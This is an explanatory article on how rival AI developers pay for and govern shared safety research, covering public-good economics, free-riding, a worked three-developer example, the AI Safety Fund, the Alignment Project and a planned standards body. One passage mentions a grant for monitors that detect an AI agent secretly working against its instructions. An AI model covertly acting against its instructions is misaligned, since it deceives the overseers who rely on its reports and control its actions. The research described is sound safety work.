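# Funding and governance of shared AI safety research by competing developers

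## Why competing developers might pay for safety research together

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and dangerous-capability testing, which measures whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. The companies that develop the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each runs its own safety research. They could also support some of this research through a *shared fund*, to which several developers contribute money or computing power and whose results all of them can use.

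Economists have studied how groups pay for shared benefits since Paul Samuelson's papers of the 1950s, mostly in the context of taxes, treaties and public works. Little of this literature deals with AI developers. Most conclusions about how a shared fund would work therefore come from models of other payers and other goods, and they apply to developers only as far as developers resemble those payers.

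### In-house work, standards and slowdowns

A developer's in-house safety work serves its own models first. The developer pays for it, directs it and decides what to publish. Recent American policy relies on this kind of work. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* quotes its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories later agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. These steps may well make a developer's own models safer, but they do not oblige it to pay for findings that a rival can use.

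Setting standards means agreeing on what every developer should do, such as which tests to run before a release or which accidents to report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body to do this, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* puts its launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Li Jia's (李佳) Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its intended tasks as supporting outside testing, setting rules for reporting incidents, following through on earlier voluntary pledges and accrediting auditors. These tasks do not include funding research, but a shared fund could help standard-setting by paying to develop new tests, since a standard can only require a test that already exists.

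An agreement to slow development limits what developers build but does not settle who pays for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists pooling computing power, setting standards and pausing development as separate forms of collaboration, and warns that a court could treat a negotiated pause as a restriction on output. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate that neither firm can change. A shared research fund would aim to raise that rate. In the model, faster safety progress favours restraint over racing, which suggests that a fund could make a slowdown easier to sustain, though the model does not include a fund.

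In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), more safety research does not replace a slower pace. Three labs race through a period of rapid progress with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Forcing every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. Holding all the labs to a common, lower share of computing power for capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. Much of the gap comes from the assumption that half of the labs' baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows only with the square root of the computing power they put in. Five times the computing power therefore yields only about 1.6 times the total safety learning. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

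### Safety findings as a public good

A *public good* is something that many people can use at once without using it up (non-rivalry) and that nobody can easily keep from others (non-excludability). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The inputs to safety research meet neither condition, since a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to another. The findings come much closer to meeting both. Once a team has worked out a better way to test models for dangerous capabilities, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Patents and secrecy may delay the spread of a finding, but Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability and robustness to reach the whole field eventually, because open publication has long been the norm there.

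A developer that acts alone has reason to do too little safety research, because it pays the whole cost of a finding but gets only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for AI developers, similarly concludes from the theory of industrial accidents that competition can push care below the efficient level when safety research has a large up-front cost and its results also benefit rivals. Evidence from actual industries is limited. One study found that more concentrated industries spent more on pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

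Developers share the damage from accidents as well as the findings. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of three labs destroys every lab's stake, but each lab weighs only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also assume that a catastrophe caused by any firm hurts them all. In their model, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms join the race. Neither model includes joint research, but their common assumption gives developers a motive that ordinary product research lacks. A developer that would be hurt by a rival's accident has something to gain from research that makes the rival's models safer.

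According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor buy it, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that reduces those harms. A shared fund helps its members take account of one another's losses but gives them no new reason to consider anyone else's. Even a fund as large as its members want could therefore be smaller than would be best for the public.

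### Findings that developers would rather keep, or that only one can use

A safety method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so its inventor may prefer not to share it. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that developers can separate from work on capabilities, including monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They consider reliability improvements and scalable oversight (ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check) closely tied to capabilities. They put evaluation methods on both lists and note that better interpretability might enable riskier applications as well as better oversight. Because one field can include both kinds of work, the members of a fund cannot separate them simply by naming the fields they will support. Developers can most easily justify paying together for advances that give little competitive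 edge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, compares these advances to the safety information that the rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus exchange.

Other findings apply only to one developer's models, and the case for funding these jointly is weak because that developer already gets the whole benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Safety training by the supplier benefits all the firms, while training that a firm does on its own data benefits only that firm. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may spend too little because its fees do not repay it for the full benefit. By analogy, a shared fund should pay for work that helps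 all developers and leave model-specific work to each of them. The analogy is loose because Tsoy's firms are customers of one supplier, and the model covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

### Three developers and one research line

An imaginary case with three developers, A, B and C, shows how these incentives combine. Each developer pays $10 million a year into a shared fund, which spends everything on one *research line* (a direction of research it can finance), called Q. Every $1 spent on Q returns $0.60 to each developer, whether or not that developer paid.

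If all three developers pay 10, the fund spends 30 and each developer receives 30 × 0.6 = 18, for a net gain of 8. A developer that pays alone receives 6 and so loses 4, so nobody starts alone. If C stops paying while A and B continue, the fund spends 20 and each developer receives 12. C then nets 12, while A and B net 2 each.

| Developers paying | Spent on Q | Benefit to each developer | Net for each payer | Net for each non-payer | Net for all three together |
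|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 8 | – | 24 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

*Free-riding* is using the results of shared research without paying for it, as C does in the second row. A developer that stops paying saves 10 and loses 6 in research benefits, so it gains 4 whatever the other two do. When C stops, A and B lose 6 each, so the three together are worse off by 8.

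If every 1 spent returns *r* to each of *n* developers, the payer loses when *r* < 1 and the group gains when *nr* > 1. This pattern occurs when both conditions hold, as they do here, where *r* is 0.6 and *nr* is 1.8. If *r* were 1.1, each developer would gain by financing Q alone and would not need partners to begin. If *r* were 0.3, the three together would get back only 0.9 for every 1 spent, so Q would not be worth their money.

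C's 12 also depends on A and B continuing to pay and on C still being able to use the results. If A and B stopped paying in response, C would net nothing, compared with 8 for staying, and the predictions of theories of stable group size depend largely on whether such a response is credible. If A and B could keep the results secret, C would do better to stay and pay. But without the findings, C's models would be less safe, and an accident at C would hurt A and B too, so excluding a non-payer also puts the paying members at risk.

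Nobody can measure the benefits of real safety research this precisely. A developer cannot observe the accident that a finding prevented, and the value of a line of research may remain unclear for years after the money is spent. The same finding may also be worth far more to one developer than to another. The figure of 0.6 shows only the direction of the incentives. Actual members would be bargaining over guesses, and a member whose bill rose with its stated benefit would have reason to understate that benefit.

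### What every fund must settle

Members of any shared fund have to decide how much each pays, what the money is spent on, and on what terms they can leave.

Instead of paying 10 each, members could, for example, pay in proportion to their revenue or the benefit they expect. However they divide the cost, the amount in the fund overstates its effect if members cut their own research to pay for it. *Additionality* is the extent to which shared money adds to safety research rather than replacing what members would have spent anyway. If A would have spent 4 on the same work in-house, its payment of 10 adds only 6.

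As long as Q is the only research line, the members have nothing to vote on. Once they can choose between Q and something else, they need a *decision rule*, a procedure that turns their votes or choices into an allocation of the budget. Under simple majority, A and B can direct all 30, including the 10 that came from C. Under unanimity, C alone can block any change. The members then keep the *current allocation*, the division of the budget that applies until they make a new decision.

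*Exit* is a developer's decision to stop contributing and give up its vote. A fund that cannot compel its members has to meet each one's *participation constraint*, the condition that the member does at least as well inside the fund as outside it. C nets 8 inside and 12 outside, so the fund falls 4 short of C's constraint. Equivalently, according to Angulo (2026) in *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?*, a member stays only if its charge is no more than the benefit it would lose by leaving. C's charge is 10 and the benefit it would lose is 6. Halving every payment would not help, because C would then pay 5 to keep a benefit of 3.

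In Angulo's example of emergency radio operators, the loss from a member leaving depends on what that member contributes. Eight relays in a ring lose one unit of service when any operator switches off, but eight in a line lose four when an operator in the middle does. The operators in the line will therefore bear a total bill of up to 20, compared with 8 for those in the ring, although both arrangements deliver the same service while everyone takes part. A developer with data or expertise that no other member could replace would be in a similar position to the middle operator, and might accept a larger charge.

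The terms of leaving can also create an *exit cost*, which is whatever a developer loses by leaving, such as a forfeited deposit or damage to its reputation, apart from the change in research it benefits from. The exit cost needed to keep a developer in the fund depends on how the members vote. Suppose A and B used a majority vote to move all 30 to work that was of no use to C. C would then net minus 10 inside the fund and zero outside it, so an exit cost below 10 would not keep it in.

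## Joint safety funds that exist or are planned

Competing AI developers already pay into two funds for safety research, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Unlike the fund of A, B and C, both also receive money from charities or governments, and neither gives the developers a published vote on how to spend it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need money from industry too.

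### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association they had founded the same year. Four philanthropic donors joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts their combined initial commitment at over $10 million. The Forum did not disclose how much each donor committed or how much of the total came from the companies.

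The money goes to researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups, not to the developers' own staff. At the launch, the Forum gave priority to new evaluations of what models can do and to *red-teaming*, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour. Its members had promised the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. This gives a developer a reason to pay that the example of A, B and C leaves out, because credit with a government can make a payment worthwhile even when the research alone returns only $0.60 on the dollar.

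The fund announced its first grants in April 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they were for researchers the fund had approached to work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The fund supported only research on deployed models, not models still in training. It planned to post the results on a public website.

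The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two benchmarks of biological risk that the fund had supported by June 2025. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with microscope images and photographs that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field can use the test whether or not they paid for it, so it is close to a public good. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but their release had to wait for a review of whether the material could help an attacker. The risk of misuse can therefore restrict access to a safety finding even when the funders want to share it.

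In the same announcement, the Forum described a separate laboratory study that it was funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The study compares novices who have a leading AI model with novices who have only the internet as they attempt a multi-step biological procedure. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results and decides when to release them. The Forum has not described a similar safeguard for choosing projects.

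In late 2024, the fund asked for second-round proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that use only an agent's visible behaviour to detect whether it is secretly working against its instructions. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting dangerous proteins, and the University of Illinois on the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which had built the two biological benchmarks, both received grants again.

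These projects mostly produce tests and monitoring tools. Rivals may have agreed to pay for them because developers can separate much of this work from their capabilities work. The fund's choice of subjects is weaker evidence of whether rivals would jointly fund interpretability or scalable oversight.

### What changed when the Forum took over the fund

At first, the four companies had the Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, run the fund with an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people experienced in making grants. The funders therefore had some influence from the beginning. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* describes a partnership that would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. But Meridian, which managed the money, was not an association of AI developers.

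Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum began to manage the fund directly. Member organisations' fees pay for the Forum, and an operating board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The fund's managers now answer to a board that represents the companies that helped finance the fund, which puts funders considerably closer to grant decisions.

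The change did not affect all the funders equally. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale to join the Forum. A charitable foundation could hardly meet that condition, so the philanthropic donors, who are half of the named funders, have no obvious route to a board seat. The Forum's announcements do not mention whether these donors had any say in the transfer.

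A surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage that would help match research to new safety priorities. This argument is reasonable, because developers know which tests they lack, and a benchmark that no developer adopts does little for safety. However, a fund that pays for evaluations of frontier models is paying people to look for faults in its funders' products, and a company may prefer that they study something else.

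No public evidence shows that a company has used its position to change a grant. The second round's subjects also predate the transfer, because the round began under Meridian. The Forum says the 11 recipients were chosen through a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. Its announcements do not show whether the advisory committee still exists or whether the operating board must approve a grant. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent obstacles to progress. In 2024, the fund had planned open competitions in three broad areas. The narrower aim might be due to the Forum's closer control or to a shrinking balance.

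Changing a fund's administrator can also change its decision rule. In the example of A, B and C, suppose an outside administrator has been spending the 30 that they pay each year. None of the developers has a vote, so no two can outvote the third. If the administrator closes and the three take over with majority voting, A and B gain control of C's 10, even though the fund's stated purpose is unchanged. C can stop paying the following year, but that does not recover the money it has already paid.

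Whether this could happen in the AI Safety Fund depends on rules that the Frontier Model Forum's announcements do not contain. The Forum's *Our purpose* records that the companies promised, when they founded the Forum, to establish a charter and arrangements for governance and funding. The Forum's summary of its governance mentions the operating board but not how many votes each member has or what majority a decision needs. The fund's announcements also contain no terms for withdrawal, such as a notice period or a right to reclaim unspent money.

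Formal withdrawal terms may matter little as long as the donors give only once. The Forum described the $10 million as initial funding in 2023 and still put the total at over $10 million in December 2025. This suggests a single pledge rather than an annual subscription like the one that A, B and C pay. If so, a company can leave by declining to give again, and the fund ends when the money runs out, without any member having to announce its exit.

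### The Alignment Project

The British government runs the other fund. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to support research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. The programme began with over £15 million from backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, two British public research funders, Canadian research bodies and several philanthropies. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

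OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of this fund, and is the only backer whose payment the Institute disclosed. Google, which helped finance the AI Safety Fund, was not listed as a backer in February 2026. Google does its own safety research and may support outside work in other ways, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it is free-riding.

The Institute assessed more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 received grants, about 7 percent of the initial applications and 60 percent of those shortlisted. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science,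 Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

The grants cover more theoretical work than those of the AI Safety Fund. LawZero, a non-profit, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to arrange rules and information to keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. These projects may take years to produce a method that developers can use, or may never produce one.

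OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of vetted projects the programme could support in that round. If so, the grant had high additionality within the fund, because it paid for proposals that had passed review but lacked funding. Whether it increased safety research overall also depends on what OpenAI did with its own budget. The company argued that developers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should explore ideas outside any company's plans. Independent work that OpenAI would never have done itself cannot replace its in-house research, but the donation could still come out of the same budget.

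Because a government body runs the competition, two companies cannot form a majority and redirect a third company's money. A company that dislikes the result can only decline to give again. The British government has a great deal of control over the programme, including whether to continue it, and a future government may have other priorities. Private interests can also remain, because in a small field the people best able to judge proposals often have proposals of their own. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member of the project's expert advisory board, and Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. The Institute's announcement states that the reviewers and the moderation board assess full proposals, but does not mention whether Bengio stood aside.

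The announcements about the Alignment Project describe no voting rights or withdrawal terms for backers. They do not show whether a backer could reclaim unspent money or reserve its contribution for certain subjects.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. A news aggregator has since reported that the body formally launched in October, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation has confirmed this, so the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is best regarded as a plan.

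The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. In Li (李)'s account, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger part. The companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The AI body might be much weaker, since its enforcement powers remain undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

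The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before their release. He expected it to need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power for large-scale testing. His proposal also allows for some public money. The three companies have not announced a budget, a formula for dividing it or a commitment to pay their shares.

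The amount the developers would have to contribute jointly depends on whether the Authority runs tests itself, which the working group has not settled. If it only set standards and certified auditors, each developer could pay for its own audits, and the common budget would cover little more than an office. If it tested models, it would need expensive staff and computing power. Some members of the group favour adding to the tests already run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, because they doubt it has enough resources to test frontier models. The Authority might then pay researchers to invent new tests, much as the AI Safety Fund does. The reported plan includes no funding for interpretability or alignment research.

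A testing body could find it easier than a research fund to keep its members, because it could refuse to test or certify the models of a company that stopped paying. This would discourage companies from leaving if customers or governments came to rely on the body's approval. The same power would make the choice of members more contentious. Li reports that the Authority would define which models need evaluation, and that it would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models at first but could include them once their models became capable enough. The founders could then set standards for rivals that had no part in writing them. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel.

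According to Li, the working group has considered several outsiders to lead the Authority, including Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. The appointees' independence from the three companies would depend on who could dismiss them and who approved their budget, neither of which is public.

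### How large the funds are

The table compares the funds with some related spending. Pounds are converted to dollars at about $1.34, the rate implied by the pound and dollar figures for OpenAI's grant.

| Money | Amount | In $ million | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all donors | over $10 million | over 10 | total since 2023 |
| Alignment Project, all backers | £27 million | 36 | total since 2025 |
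| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | £5.6 million | 7.5 | once, in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, budget | about £66 million | 88 | each year |
| Equivalent US agency, budget | $10 million | 10 | each year |
| Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for British biosecurity work | up to £200 million | up to 268 | not stated |

The two funds total about $46 million over several years, some of it from governments and charities. That is roughly half the AI Security Institute's annual spending, going by the budgets in Mint's *AI oversight*. The British government has since promised the Institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A, B and C together pay 30 a year, so they would exceed the two funds' combined total in their second year.

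The sums are tiny relative to the developers' income. OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At that rate, the company takes in the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project in less than two hours. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, a September report based on unnamed sources, would reduce the time to about an hour. A comparison with OpenAI's spending on its own safety research would be more useful because it would show how far the company relies on shared work, but the two funds' announcements do not include that figure.

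These funds are too small to provide much evidence about whether competitors can overcome free-riding. A company can justify paying $7.5 million for the goodwill alone, even if it expects almost nothing from the research. The incentive to stop paying would matter much more in a fund that took a noticeable share of each member's safety budget, and no group of developers has yet tried to run one.

Developers have offered much larger amounts as access to their own products. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project. But a credit probably costs the developer less than its face value, and the recipient can spend it only on the donor's models. If A paid its 10 in such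 credits, the fund could not use them to hire researchers or to test the models of B and C.

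## Dividing the cost so that members stay

A, B and C have each paid 10 so far, but they could divide the bill differently. The division determines whether each member is better off with the fund than without it. It does much less to stop a member from leaving and using the results for free.

### Formulas for setting contributions

Equal shares look fair in the example because Q is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that every $1 spent on Q returns $0.90 to A, $0.60 to B and $0.30 to C. A budget of 30 still produces 54 in benefits, but A receives 27, B 18 and C 9. Suppose also that A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the group's revenue, and 40, 40 and 20 percent of its computing power. The table divides a total bill *T* of 30 among *n* members. *R*, *K* and *B* stand for a member's revenue, computing power and benefit, and *φ* for its Shapley value, explained below.

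| Rule | Charge to member *i* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | *T* / *n* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue | *T* × *Rᵢ* / sum of all *R* | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Computing power | *T* × *Kᵢ* / sum of all *K* | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Benefit | *T* × *Bᵢ* / sum of all *B* | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Shapley value | *Bᵢ* − *φᵢ* | 15.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

Equal shares require no information about the members, but here C pays 10 for a benefit of 9 and would rather the fund did not exist. Shares could instead be based on revenue, which auditors can check, although a company that sells AI alongside many other products has some freedom to decide how much of its income to count. Computing power may be a better measure than revenue of the danger a developer's models pose, but developers rent chips as well as own them, and few want rivals to know how many they use. Neither measure necessarily matches how much a member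 benefits from the research.

Charging by benefit gives every member the same return, $1.80 for each $1 it pays. Its weakness is that only A knows what Q is worth to A. If A claims a benefit of $0.60 instead of $0.90 for each $1 spent on Q, its charge falls from 15 to 12. If all three members report half of their true benefits, the reported total is 27, less than the bill of 30, and they reject a project worth 54.

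The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is what a member adds to the group on average over every order in which the members could join. Let *v*(*S*) be the net gain that a group *S* could achieve by financing Q alone, or zero if it would make a loss. A and B could achieve 45 − 30 = 15, A and C 6, and all three 24. B and C would make a loss, as would any developer alone. A therefore adds nothing when it joins first, 15 when it joins after B, 6 when it joins after C, and 24 when it joins last. Two of the six orders put A first and two put it last, so its average is (0 + 0 + 15 + 6 + 24 + 24) / 6 = 11.5. Subtracting this from its benefit of 27 leaves a charge of 15.5. The general formula is

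*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*.

This rule rewards a member for being hard to replace, but it needs an estimate for every possible group, which means 7 estimates for three members and 1,023 for ten. It also depends on reported benefits, and the same false report by A would now save A 3.5 instead of 3. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. The Shapley value assumes that everyone ends up in the group and that every order of joining is equally likely, but in the paper's model of a pollution treaty some orders never occur.

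None of the five rules stops free-riding. A member that leaves saves its charge *c* but loses the return *r* on each dollar of it, so it gains (1 − *r*) × *c*. If the others continue to pay, this is a gain for any member with a positive charge, as long as each developer's return is below $1. Under equal shares, A would gain 1 by leaving, B 4 and C 7, a total of 12. Charging by benefit lowers the total to 9, because it puts more of the bill on A, which would lose almost as much as it saved by leaving.

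### The most that a member will pay

Angulo's radio operators will agree to pay because each of them brings a relay as well as money. If the network produces *L* units of service with everyone active and *L₋ᵢ* after operator *i* leaves, and each unit is worth *b* to every operator, then *i* will pay at most *b* × (*L* − *L₋ᵢ*). Together, the operators can cover any bill up to the sum of these maximums. Each operator's minimum charge is the part of the bill that the others cannot cover within their own maximums.

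If three relays form a line and *b* is 1, the network loses one unit of service when an operator at either end leaves and two when the middle operator leaves, so the ceilings are 1, 2 and 1. If the bill is 3, the middle operator has to pay between 1 and 2. Either end operator could pay nothing, but not both. If the relays formed a triangle instead, every ceiling would be 1 and each operator would have to pay exactly 1. If any division of the bill keeps every operator in the network, charging in proportion to the ceilings does too.

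Charging every member the same amount can waste much of this willingness to pay. The eight operators in a line will together pay up to 20, but only 8 if operators whose departure would do more damage cannot be charged more than the others. Incomplete information also lowers the total. If each operator can verify only the part of the network within two links of its own relay, the ceilings they can justify add up to 10. A fund for AI research would have the same problem if it could not verify how much a member's data or expertise contributed to the results.

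Even with full information, the ceilings total much less than the research is worth. The eight operators together receive 64 units, 8 each, but will pay at most 20 in total. The ratio of what they will pay to what they receive approaches one quarter as the line grows, and Angulo proves that no other network of five or more operators can support a larger bill. An operator deciding whether to leave considers its own loss but not the equal loss its departure imposes on each of the others.

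In the original example, no charge is within C's ceiling if C contributes only money. Suppose C also gives the fund's researchers access to its models, which makes the results worth 5 more to each developer. C would then lose 6 + 5 = 11 by leaving, so it would stay if charged 10. C would not stay if the access made the results more useful only to A and B.

A promise to replace a departing member's money has the opposite effect. If A and B raised their payments to 15 each to keep the budget at 30, C would lose nothing by leaving and would gain 10 instead of 4. A and B would have reason to pay more, since each would net 3 instead of 2. A fund that guarantees its researchers a stable budget could make leaving more attractive.

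Angulo also considers groups that leave together. If every charge is within its ceiling, so that nobody gains by leaving alone, no group can gain by leaving together, even if its members compensate one another. A joint departure destroys at least as much output as the departure of any one member, so each member loses at least as much as it would have lost alone. In the example, each of *t* developers that leave together saves 10 and loses 6*t*, so a developer gains 4 by leaving alone but loses 2 if it leaves with one other.

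This result holds only if no member's benefit falls as output grows, though benefits may differ between members and need not rise in proportion to output. Safety research could fail this condition if a finding also improved a rival's products. The remaining members must also continue to take part, and the charging rule must stay the same. The result covers members that simply leave, but not a group that leaves while bringing in an outsider, or a chain of departures in which each one gives the next member a reason to go.

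### Why two members stay and one leaves

Whether C leaves depends on how it expects A and B to respond. A and B could threaten to dissolve the fund if C leaves, but once C had left, each would net 2 by continuing the fund and nothing by closing it. The threat is not credible, so C can expect to net 12 by leaving.

A cannot then gain by leaving too. If A left, B would lose 4 by paying alone and would stop, so A would get nothing instead of 2. B is in the same position, so exactly two members stay. The earlier calculation, in which a developer gained 4 by stopping payment whatever the others did, held the others' payments fixed, whereas here the remaining member reacts.

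Economists call a group *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. The group of A and B meets both conditions, since C would go from 12 to 8 by rejoining. In a fund like this one, the stable number of members is the smallest number *s* for which *s* × *r* exceeds 1, because if one member left, the fund would no longer be worth continuing. With ten developers and a return to each of $0.30 per dollar contributed, four would pay. Each payer would net 2 and each non-payer 12. If all ten paid, each would net 20.

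Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993, and Scott Barrett in 1994, applied the same two tests of stability to environmental treaties. According to Grabisch and colleagues, these studies found that without additional incentives only a few countries, typically two or three, would join. Later work with a common form of costs and benefits put the maximum at four, however many countries there were. Larger groups can be stable when countries differ, but mainly if they include countries that contribute little to reducing pollution. As with AI developers, no authority can make countries join. However, treaty members choose how far to cut pollution, whereas A, B and C pay a fixed amount.

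The theory does not determine which developer gets to leave. Each would rather be outside with 12 than inside with 2, so all three might try to leave first. If two succeeded, the fund would collapse.

In other treaty models, a single departure ends the whole agreement, so C would stay. A contract could make such a collapse more believable by cancelling every payment unless all members pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies a similar condition to a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large profits. The pledge binds only if every competitor signs, so a firm cannot refuse and still benefit from the others' promises. Joining is then rational for any firm that prefers universal membership to none.

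Bova and colleagues also compare firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead with firms that sign afterwards, and conclude that early signatories would rarely want to back out. In their model, however, firms pay only after winning a race, not every year, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A and B would have a more immediate reason to abandon such a contract, because after C left, both would prefer to remove the condition and net 2 each. The contract would therefore need a trustee who had to return the money and whom A and B could not overrule.

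### How large an exit cost must be

If leaving costs C 4, C nets 12 − 4 = 8, the same as if it stays. This is also true of A and B while all three are members, so an exit cost of 4 is just enough to keep everyone in, and any higher cost makes leaving worse than staying.

Grabisch and colleagues find a similar threshold in an example with four countries. Pollution harms three of them but not the fourth. Each country benefits from its own emissions, and treaty members choose emissions that maximise their joint payoff. Countries join or leave one at a time when doing so makes them better off. Without an exit cost, every sequence ends with a treaty between two of the three harmed countries, even though a treaty of all four would cut total emissions from 15.7 to 11.3 and produce the largest combined payoff.

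Country 4 would gain the most by leaving the full treaty, since it receives 3.076 as a member and 4.5 outside. The difference, 1.424, is the smallest exit cost at which no country wants to leave any treaty. These figures are payoffs in an invented example, so they do not indicate how much a developer should forfeit for leaving.

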